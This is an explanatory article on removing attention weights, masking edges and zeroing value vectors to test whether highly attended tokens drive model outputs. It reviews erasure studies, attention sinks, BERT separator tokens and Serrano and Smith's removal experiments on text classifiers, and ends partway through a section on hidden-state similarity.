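# Removing attention to test whether highly attended tokens matter

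## What attention weights are and what it means to remove one

Attention is an operation in neural networks that moves information between positions in a text. To update the vector at one position, the network gives each position it can draw on a share between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, and adds up their vectors in those proportions. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, repeat this in many layers, while earlier translation systems and text classifiers used it once or twice. The weights are easy to inspect, and people often take a high weight on a word to mean that the word drove the output. Researchers test this by removing attention. They set a large weight to zero or cut the link between two positions, then run the network again and measure how much the output changes.

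### Scores, weights and values

A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. For example, if each word in "France has its capital in" is one token, the model has to predict the next token, "Paris", from the vector at "in".

An attention head updates that vector by computing a query for the position that reads, and a key and a value for each position that it can read. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, score each pair by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension. With $i$ for the query position (the token that reads) and $j$ for the key position (the token that it reads), the score is

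$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head then averages the value vectors with those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose that at "in" the scores are 2 for "France", 1 for "capital" and 0 for the other three tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1 for each of the rest. Dividing each by their total gives "France" a weight of 0.56, "capital" 0.21 and the others just under 0.08 each. These weights are shares of an average of the tokens' value vectors, so how much "France" adds also depends on its value vector. If that vector is close to zero, "France" adds little despite its large weight.

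A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer and 6 layers in each of its two halves. Each head in each layer therefore has its own attention weight from "in" to "France".

Each layer adds its results to what the position already held. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update, with normalisation left out, as

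$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $\ell$ and $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Researchers call the running sum at a position its residual stream. Since the feed-forward network never looks sideways, attention is the only way for information to cross from one position to another. And since each layer only adds, a position keeps its earlier contents even when attention contributes nothing new.

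Models that predict the next token also need a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. Before the softmax, the mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get zero weight. In the example, "its" can attend to "France" and "has" but not to "capital", while "in" can attend to all five tokens, including itself. An attention edge is the link from one query position to one key position. Five tokens under a causal mask have 15 edges per head, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have 2,160 edges for this text.

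### What a position holds after several layers

After the first layer, the vector at "capital" also contains some information from "France", "has" and "its", and later layers mix in more. Such a vector is called a contextualised representation. If "in" puts a high weight on "capital" in the tenth layer, it may well be receiving information about France.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer transformer without a causal mask. They ran 21,723 tokens through the model and used gradients to estimate how sensitive each internal vector was to each input token. After one layer, the input token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector's total sensitivity. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the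 original one at 30% of positions.

In the same experiments, however, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could still recover the original token for 93% of the final vectors. Gradient shares measure the effect of very small changes to the input, so they are only a rough guide to where information came from. A vector can also retain enough information to identify its own word while most of its content comes from elsewhere. It is therefore usually safe to label a position with its word, but much less safe to assume that attention to that position means the model is using that word.

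### Heatmaps, faithfulness and erasure

Researchers have read attention weights as importance since the mechanism was introduced. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built an English-to-French system that computed new weights over the English words for each French word it produced. They plotted the weights as a grid to see which English positions the system had treated as more important. The plots looked sensible. For example, English "the" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the noun, and when the system produced "l'homme", it spread its weight for "l'" over both "the" and "man". But they also state that each weighted vector holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby, so the weight on a position may reflect information from other words.

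In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of their design. But *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, published the same year, compared attention with the output of a conventional word-alignment tool and reported that attention could link words in ways that matched neither the tool nor intuition.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) give the typical case for classifiers. A heatmap of a negative film review highlights the word "waste", and readers are strongly tempted to conclude that "waste" produced the verdict. To show that this view was common, they quote *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which says attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The original sentence goes on to limit this claim to tasks that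 align inputs with outputs, such as translation, but Jain and Wallace omit that limit.

The heatmap of the film review may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Highlighting "waste" is plausible whatever the network did. They therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude correct answers supplied by people, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to account for the error. They want faithfulness measured in degrees, since almost any method has a counterexample. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argue that whether attention explains anything depends on how one defines explanation.

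Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare it with the heatmap. Tests of faithfulness are therefore proxies with their own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes, and their results can vary across tasks and models. One such test, erasure, removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most relevant, on the assumption that this should change the decision.

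Li and colleagues developed this idea into a general method before the dispute over attention began. They set part of a trained network's representation to zero, or removed a word, and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In sentiment classification, erasing "masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps) and 3.3 in a plain recurrent network, so a word's importance depends on the model as much as on the text. Some words had negative scores, which means the model did better without them. For example, the LSTM did better on "flat, but with a revelatory performance" without "revelatory".

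They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. A long text has too many combinations to try them all, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose which words to delete. It earned a reward for changing the label, and the reward was smaller when it deleted more words. This search starts from the label the original model chose, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's later advice better than the scores based on correct labels do.

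In the same paper, Li and colleagues found that a single dimension of GloVe, a set of 50-dimensional word vectors, dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. Erasure without retraining measures what a trained network relies on, which can be quite different from what the task requires.

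Redundancy in the trained network causes the opposite problem. Erasure tests usually assume that parts contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in the literature but do not endorse. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this assumption fails when two components do the same job, because removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one.

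### Deleting a word, zeroing a weight, blocking an edge

Experimenters can take "France" away from the model in several ways, and the results mean different things.

The bluntest method is to delete the word from the input. Jain and Wallace do this one word at a time and call it leave-one-out. If "France" is deleted from "France has its capital in", the model receives only "has its capital in" and computes every vector without "France". This tests whether the prediction depends on the word by any route. But the remaining text is odd, so part of any change in the output may come from broken grammar or shifted positions.

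A second option is to leave the text unchanged and set an item's weight to zero at one attention layer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, do this at the last attention layer of text classifiers, then renormalise the remaining weights, which means rescaling them to sum to 1. The layers below have already run, so in the example, "its" and "capital" would still carry whatever they took from "France" earlier. The experimenter learns whether the output needed this position's vector at this layer, given what the other vectors already held. Serrano and Smith say they test the importance of intermediate representations, which they call a lower bar than explaining the whole decision from the input words.

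Blocking an edge is more selective. In the method that Geva and colleagues call attention knockout, the experimenter sets the score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, the same device as the causal mask, in every head of a layer and usually across several neighbouring layers. "In" can then no longer read "France" in those layers, though "its" and "capital" still can, and "in" can still read them. A fall in the probability of "Paris" indicates that needed information was passing directly between the two positions at that depth. (Geva and colleagues call the reading position the "source" and the position it reads the "target". In translation research the "source" is the text being read, so the terms trade places.)

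In a model with one attention layer and one query, zeroing an attention weight and renormalising the rest is the same operation as blocking an edge. The two operations differ in deep transformers, where the experimenter has to decide which query positions, heads and layers lose access to the token.

### Measuring the change

Suppose the model can only answer "Paris", "Lyon" or "Nice". Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 before an intervention, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after it.

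A decision flip is a change in the top-scoring class or token. No flip occurs here, since "Paris" still scores highest. Flips are easy to understand and match the question people usually have when they look at a heatmap, but counting flips misses large changes in the scores that leave the top choice the same and includes tiny ones that change it.

The probability of the original answer, "Paris", fell from 0.8 to 0.5. This is a relative drop of 37.5%, which can't be seen by checking only whether the answer flipped. The relative change doesn't show which other answers gained the lost probability.

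Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole output distribution before, $p$, with the one after, $q$, by way of their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p_y \ln\frac{p_y}{m_y} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q_y \ln\frac{q_y}{m_y}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. In the example, it is 0.066. Papers apply it to different distributions, which matters when comparing their results. Serrano and Smith use it to compare outputs. Jain and Wallace use it to compare two sets of attention weights, and they compare outputs by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

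The last measure uses logits, the raw scores that the final softmax converts into probabilities. Because the softmax divides every exponential by the same total, the logit difference between two answers equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" falls from $\ln 8 = 2.08$ to $\ln 1.25 = 0.22$. This measure stays sensitive when the model is nearly certain and probabilities can change little. But the experimenter has to pick the rival answer, and an intervention that lowers both logits equally does not change the difference.

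### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that the most attended token matters treats attention weights as a guide to importance. Testing it means checking, across many inputs, whether the most attended token affects the output more than tokens with lower weights do. The claim that an edge carries needed information is only about one link in one model. It can be true of an edge with a modest weight if the value vector is large or holds something that no other position supplies, and it can be false of the edge with the highest weight.

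Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. If "Paris" stays likely after attention from "in" to "France" is removed, the model may still depend entirely on the word "France" and get that information through "its" or "capital". If "Paris" becomes unlikely, the link was needed, but its attention weight may have been small, and it may have carried information beyond the word "France" itself.

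## How much an output can change when an attention weight is removed

An attention head outputs a weighted average, so the immediate effect of removing one item can be calculated with simple algebra. The effect depends on whether the experimenter rescales the remaining weights, and this choice alone can turn no effect into a very large one.

### Two formulas for removal

Let $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ be a head's output at one query position. Plain zeroing sets $\alpha_k$ to zero and leaves the other weights alone. The sum loses one term, so the output changes by

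$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} = -\alpha_k v_k$$

Keeping every weight and setting $v_k$ to zero has exactly the same effect on the output.

After plain zeroing, the remaining weights sum to only $1-\alpha_k$. Renormalisation divides what is left by that total, and the change becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{renorm}} = \frac{o - \alpha_k v_k}{1-\alpha_k} - o = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(o - v_k)$$

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *CAOTE* and use the length of the change to decide which tokens a language model can drop from its memory.

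The fraction $\alpha_k/(1-\alpha_k)$ grows quickly, from 0.11 at a weight of 0.1 to 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. But $o$ also moves closer to $v_k$ as $\alpha_k$ grows, which offsets much of this growth. If $r$ is the average of the other value vectors under their rescaled weights, the change in the output equals $\alpha_k(r - v_k)$, so its length cannot exceed the distance between $v_k$ and $r$.

A minus-infinity mask produces the renormalised change, because the masked term also disappears from the total by which the softmax divides. Every other weight becomes

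$$\alpha_i' = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j) - \exp(s_k)} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_k}$$

In the "France has its capital in" example, masking "France" raises the weight of "capital" from 0.21 to 0.48 and each of the others from just under 0.08 to 0.17. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) gives the general rule for any number of blocked pairs, which is to multiply the weights by a mask of zeros and ones and then divide each query's weights by their remaining total. The attention knockout of Geva and colleagues is therefore a renormalised removal in every head where it is applied. For plain zeroing, the experimenter has to edit the weights or the values after the softmax.

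The formulas also apply to a set of items, with $\alpha_k$ as their total weight and $v_k$ as their weighted average. Renormalisation fails only when the removed items have all the weight, because the remaining weights then sum to zero. Serrano and Smith substitute a zero vector in that case.

### Redundant tokens and empty tokens

Renormalised removal does not change the output when $v_k$ equals $o$. Suppose three tokens have the same value vector $v$ and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their weighted average is $v$, both before and after the top token is removed and the other two weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The most attended token is redundant because the others supply the same content. Recurrent classifiers can come close to this case, since their hidden states at different positions are often similar.

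Zeroing the same token's weight without renormalising leaves $0.4v$, which points in the same direction as $v$ but has less than half its length. Serrano and Smith renormalise to avoid this shrinkage. Their models never produced such shrunken outputs in training, so how the models respond to them might reveal little about how they normally behave.

With an empty token the results are the other way round. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero, and two other tokens with value vectors $u$ and $w$ have weights of 0.05 each. The head outputs

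$$o = 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.05u + 0.05w = 0.05(u+w)$$

Setting the sink's weight to zero without renormalising doesn't change the output. Removing the sink and renormalising raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, so the output becomes $0.5(u+w)$, ten times as large. Researchers would therefore find the most attended token irrelevant if they used plain zeroing, but might find it vital if they used a mask.

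Serrano and Smith renormalise so that the later layers don't receive a vector unlike those in training, but in this case renormalising may cause that problem. The head normally outputs a small vector on this input, and the mask forces it to output a large one. Masking measures the combined effect of removing what the token's own vector adds and moving its share of attention elsewhere, whereas plain zeroing measures only the first.

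### When the decision flips

Consider a classifier that multiplies $o$ by a fixed vector and chooses class A if the result is positive and class B if it is negative, with no bias term. Since this readout is linear, each token has its own class score, and the final score is the weighted average of these. Let the weights be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the class scores +2, +1 and −1. The final score is

$$0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot (-1) = 1.4$$

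Without the top token, the sum is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, or 0.5 after renormalisation, so the classifier still chooses class A. If the third token's score is −4 instead, the sum before removal is 1.1, and removing the top token changes the decision.

| Score of the third token | Before removal | Plain zeroing | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

The top token has the same weight and content in both rows. Only the least attended token differs, and it determines whether removing the top token flips the decision. In general, removing a token flips a decision for class A when the token's weighted score is larger than the final score. The top token contributes 1.2, so removing it flips the decision in the second row, where the final score is 1.1, but not in the first, where it is 1.4. When the decision doesn't flip, the remaining tokens together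 favor the same class, but the top token may still have supplied most of the score, as it did in the first row.

If the final score is the logit difference between the classes, the probability of class A in the first row falls from 0.80 to 0.55 with plain zeroing and to 0.62 with renormalisation.

Renormalisation multiplies the remaining score by a positive number, so in this classifier it never affects whether the decision flips. It can if the classifier has a bias term. With a bias of −0.3, the first row's score starts at 1.1. Plain zeroing lowers it to −0.1, which flips the decision, but zeroing with renormalisation lowers it only to 0.2, which does not. In a deep transformer, many nonlinear steps follow the attention layer, so the two methods can give different results there too.

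### BERT's attention to separator tokens

BERT's input contains a separator token after each segment of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that over half of its attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Most inputs were 128 tokens long and had two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

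Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to separators works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its specialised function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head can't avoid attending to something. Clark and colleagues doubted another explanation, that separators collect information about a whole segment for other positions to use, because heads at the separator positions put more than 90% of their attention on the separators themselves instead of on the rest of the segment.

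"What Does BERT Look At?" reports the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separator tokens becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. The paper concludes that attending more or less to a separator hardly changes BERT's output.

However, this experiment measured gradients and did not remove any weights. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in one weight while the others stay fixed, and under that condition $o$ changes in proportion to $v_k$. The result is therefore evidence only about plain zeroing, and only to the extent that the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a large one. It does not show what would happen if a mask shifted half of a head's attention onto other words.

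### Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

If a head does nothing when it attends to a separator, the separator's value vector should be short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, checked this. They write a head's contribution to its layer as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They then rank tokens by the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. This is also the length of the change that plain zeroing would make to the head's contribution, so their measure gives the immediate result of that intervention without running it.

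Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences. Separators, classification tokens and punctuation had large weights but generally small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were higher. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the no-op explanation. They also say Clark and colleagues showed that changing the weights does not affect BERT's predictions, which is a stronger claim than the gradients support.

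Vector length mattered less for ordinary tokens. Within a head, it typically varied by about 22% around the average, so the weights alone give a fair idea of how much most tokens contribute. But common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length), while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency. In a German-to-English translation system, the weighted lengths gave more accurate word alignments than the weights did.

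Later researchers agreed that attention weights need correcting but disagreed about how. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) also accounted for the residual connection, which carries a position's existing contents forward, and the normalisation that follows it. With both included, mixing tokens through attention affected BERT's internal vectors less than previously assumed. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is why discarding learned attention patterns often does little harm.

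Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that a weighted vector's length doesn't capture its direction and can be dominated by a few dimensions with extreme values. They instead score each token by how close its weighted vector is to the output of the whole attention block. They then combined these scores across layers and tested the resulting ranking by deleting the top-ranked words from the input. The method beat gradient-based rankings on three models and four datasets.

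Ferrando and colleagues measure how close each value vector is to the output after multiplying it by its attention weight, whereas the removal formula compares the unweighted $v_k$ with $o$. In the example of three identical value vectors, ignoring the residual connection, the weighted vectors are $0.6v$, $0.3v$ and $0.1v$. The first is closest to the output $v$ and gets the highest score, although removing that token and renormalising the remaining weights doesn't change the output. Their score describes what makes up the output, but doesn't show whether the other tokens could have supplied the same thing.

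*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) returned to intervening on the model, with a method called Value Zeroing. The method sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the output of the whole layer changes, including its feed-forward network. The test used sentences in which a single word determines which form is grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", BERT has to predict a masked "do", and only "pictures" rules out "does". Raw attention weights did worse than random scores at identifying such words. The 2020 length measure did much better, the 2021 version suggested that BERT hardly used them, and Value Zeroing ranked them highly throughout the layers. The comparison assumes that BERT relies on those words, which is plausible given its 96% accuracy on the task. *Homophone Disambiguation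 Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extended Value Zeroing and the length measure to speech models.

Goel and colleagues put the renormalised formula to practical use. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and when memory runs out, common methods discard the tokens with the lowest attention scores. They discard the token whose removal would change the attention output least:

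$$c_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,\lVert o - v_k \rVert$$

Adding this to three existing methods improved their average results on long-document tasks, by over 30% for one method. The gain was not guaranteed, because the formula describes a single attention output, while a discarded token is also unavailable to every later query. The gain suggests that the size of the immediate change is a useful guide to which tokens can be discarded.

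### Empty sinks after BERT

Training experiments also fit the no-op explanation. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) gave BERT's attention heads two other ways to produce small outputs, a softmax with stretched and clipped weights and a gate that scales down the head's update. Heads still learned partial no-ops, but these no longer required extreme values elsewhere in the network. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that a language model with 124 million parameters put 6.0% of its attention on the first position, where value vectors were 0.42 times as long as at later positions. In a variant with an extra softmax entry that belonged to no token, attention to the first position fell to 0.5%, and value vectors there were 0.99 times as long as at later positions. This comparison used one training run per variant.

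A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token and still outputs almost nothing has to be reading a short vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound. If the sink has a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

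The other tokens have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$, so they can cancel very little of the sink's contribution to the output. For example, if the sink's weight is 0.9, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.17.

In pretrained vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found both such empty sinks and sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, which add much the same vector to many positions. Zeroing an empty sink's value changed the final image representations little, but removing attention to it changed them substantially more, as in the example with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. For the sinks with ordinary values, both interventions had substantial effects. A sink with a high weight can therefore be of either kind.

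But a larger change in an attention layer's output does not always mean a larger change in the model's final output. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-control model whose opening token receives a lot of attention and has a short value vector. Masking this token changed the attention layer's output 1.91 times as much as zeroing its value did, on average, excluding positions where the token held nearly all the attention weight. Yet over 15 starting states, masking changed the robot's planned actions much less, with a median deviation of 0.036 compared with 0.238 for zeroing the value.

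Replacing the token's value vector with its value from a different scene produced a deviation of only 0.003. The model therefore seems to use this vector as a nearly constant offset, and it depends on the vector's presence even though the vector is short and contains almost no information about the scene. Zheng and colleagues considered whether masking did less damage because the other tokens, whose weights increased, reproduced the missing contribution. The larger change at the attention layer is evidence against this explanation, and they leave open how the two changes develop through the later layers.

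## Removing the most attended words and sentences from trained classifiers

The easiest way to test whether highly attended items matter is to use a classifier whose last attention layer feeds directly into its output. That layer has only one query, and no later attention layer can compensate for what an experimenter removes. Serrano and Smith trained 24 such classifiers, removed attention weights one at a time and then in ranked order, and recorded when the decision changed. Other researchers then investigated why so many decisions had not changed, and redesigned the classifiers to make attention a better guide.

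### The 24 classifiers

For one dataset, Yahoo Answers, the model sorts questions into ten topics. For the other three, it predicts the ratings of reviews from IMDB (ten classes), Amazon and Yelp (five classes each). The average text length ranges from 73 words for Amazon to 395 for IMDB, and the test sets range from 13,548 texts for IMDB to 650,000 for Amazon.

Half of the classifiers are hierarchical attention networks, which use attention first to combine the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and then to combine the sentence vectors into one vector for the whole text. The other half are flat networks, with a single attention layer over all the words. In both, a linear layer turns the final vector into class probabilities. Serrano and Smith removed weights only at the last attention layer, so they removed sentences from the hierarchical networks and word positions from the flat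 ones. After each removal they renormalised the remaining weights.

Each design came in three versions, which differ in how much the vectors mix before they reach the attention layer. A recurrent encoder (a bidirectional GRU) reads the sequence in both directions, so each vector can hold information from anywhere in it. A convolutional encoder combines each item with at most two neighbours on either side. The third version has no encoder, so in a flat network the attention layer averages word embeddings.

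### Removing one item

For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the most attended item and, in a separate run, another item chosen at random. They measured the effect of each removal as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the classifier's outputs before and after it. In the vast majority of texts, removing the most attended item changed the output more than removing the random one. Where the random item had the larger effect, the difference between the two effects was nearly always close to zero, and the two items tended to have similar attention weights.

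The most attended item usually matters more than a random one, but often not by much. Even when its attention weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, removing either one frequently had almost the same effect. The effects differed clearly only at larger gaps, when a single item received most of the attention.

Counting decision flips gives a similar result. The table shows the percentage of test texts for which each removal flipped the decision of the hierarchical network with a recurrent encoder.

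| Dataset | Both removals | Only the top sentence | Only the random sentence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

Among cases where exactly one of the two removals flipped the decision, 74% (Amazon) to 90% (IMDB) were flipped by removing the most attended sentence. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these networks typically attend to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over the text. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

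Another possible cause is that the text has a decisive item but the model puts its highest weight elsewhere. A test in the paper's appendix helps to distinguish the two causes. It removes the item with the highest product of attention weight and gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the predicted class's probability rises with that item's weight. This product estimates how much the probability would fall if the experimenter set the weight to zero without renormalising the remaining weights.

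In the hierarchical recurrent networks, removing the sentence with the highest product flipped 10.8 to 18.4% of decisions, compared with 9.2 to 14.4% for the most attended sentence. Most decisions stayed the same either way, plausibly because the evidence was spread out. The gap was much larger in the flat convolutional network for Amazon reviews, where removing the most attended word position flipped 8.1% of decisions and removing the position with the highest product flipped 35.4%. More than a third of these reviews therefore had a single decisive position, and in most of them a different position received the most attention.

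### Removing items in ranked order

Removing one item can't show whether a group of highly attended items drives a classifier's decision, so Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention, highest first, until the decision changed. They recorded the fraction of items removed. If the attention ranking reflects importance, removing a few items should be enough to change the decision.

Checking every possible set of items was again impractical, so they compared removing items in order of attention weight with three other orders: random, by gradient, and by gradient times attention weight. They did not treat any of these as the correct ranking. If another order often flips the decision with fewer removals, then attention order often misses a smaller set that would flip it.

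A small example shows how attention order can do badly. Suppose a two-class model attends to four sentences with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their class scores are −1, +3, +2 and −3. The weighted sum is 0.6, so the model chooses class A. In attention order, the first removal raises the sum to 1.0, the second lowers it to 0.1, and only the third flips the decision, at −0.3. Gradient order starts with the second sentence, and removing that sentence alone takes the sum to −0.3. (Renormalisation changes the size of these sums but not their signs.)

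The most attended sentence in the example supports class B, so removing it makes the model more confident in class A. Attention weights are never negative and measure how much a vector counts, not which class it supports. The gradient does include the class a vector supports, which gives it an advantage in any test that removes items until the predicted class changes.

Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict in this way. On a looser definition, attention would succeed if it identified the vectors that push hardest towards any class, but they saw no good way to test this without decision flips. The results of their ranked test are therefore strong evidence against using attention to rank the reasons for a particular decision, but weaker evidence against using it to rank influence in general.

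Removing words or sentences in order of attention often flipped decisions sooner than removing them in random order, but in many cases it was much slower than both gradient-based orders. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order was. Ordering by gradient times attention was often slightly better than ordering by gradient alone.

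If no removal flipped the decision, Serrano and Smith finally replaced the attention output with a vector of zeros. A model assigns some class to that vector too, so the decision might never flip for a text already in that class. They excluded such texts from these comparisons, along with texts that had only one item.

They also write that removing the top item by gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the most attended item in 14 of the 24 models, but their tables show this in only 10. From the count of 14, they infer that gradient order gains most of its advantage on texts that need several removals. The tables support this for the flat recurrent networks, where removing the top item by gradient flipped 7.7 to 11.0% of decisions and removing the most attended item flipped 7.9 to 14.6%. Gradient order was still faster overall there, so it must have caught up after the first removal.

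In many models, flipping a decision took a surprisingly large number of removals, whatever the order of removal. The flat recurrent networks usually attend to hundreds of words, most of them with tiny weights, yet a large share of these often had to be removed. For several combinations of model and ranking, the median or even the lower quartile of the fraction removed was at or close to 1, meaning practically everything. An explanation hundreds of words long is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

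### Why recurrent encoders delay the flip

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders copy the evidence from a few informative words into the vectors at many other positions, so removing the most attended positions would leave many copies behind. If so, decisions should flip after fewer removals when the encoder mixes less information across positions.

In the ranked test, flat networks with convolutional encoders changed their decisions after far fewer removals than those with recurrent encoders. The difference was smaller in hierarchical networks, probably because a convolution that spans two neighbours on each side covers most of a text with only a few sentences. Networks without an encoder needed a much smaller fraction removed. On Amazon reviews, the flat network without an encoder needed more than half of its positions removed for only 12.4% of texts under the slowest of the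 four removal orders, and for 0.5% under the fastest.

The single-item test shows the same pattern at the two extremes, recurrent encoders and no encoder. Removing the most attended sentence flipped 9.2 to 14.4% of decisions in hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders and 20.7 to 41.4% in those without an encoder. Results for convolutional encoders were mixed, ranging from 4.5% on Yahoo Answers to 18.1% on IMDB.

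However, models without an encoder are probably easier to flip partly because they are more brittle, which is unrelated to copies. They are mostly less accurate (46.1% against 50.3% for the hierarchical networks on IMDB, for example), and Serrano and Smith describe their decision boundaries as more brittle. Removing a random sentence flipped 6.2 to 19.8% of decisions in the hierarchical networks without an encoder, compared with 1.8 to 5.4% in the recurrent ones.

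Brittleness should make decisions flip sooner under every ranking, though, so it doesn't explain why attention caught up with the gradient when there was no encoder. In the ranked test on these models, attention order was generally as good as gradient order or better. In the flat models, removing the most attended word flipped more decisions than removing the top word by gradient on all four datasets, for example 27.9% against 11.4% on IMDB. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient still did better than either alone, at 36.8%.

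Attention therefore ranks items best when each vector still represents only its own word. Serrano and Smith add that recurrent encoders copy information between words' vectors, which may partly explain why Jain and Wallace, who also used these encoders, found that changing attention barely affected decisions.

### Making hidden states less alike

If copying is the problem, a classifier whose hidden states stay distinct should have more informative attention weights. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tested this with LSTM classifiers. They first measured how similar the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_m$ of a text are by a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states:

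$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

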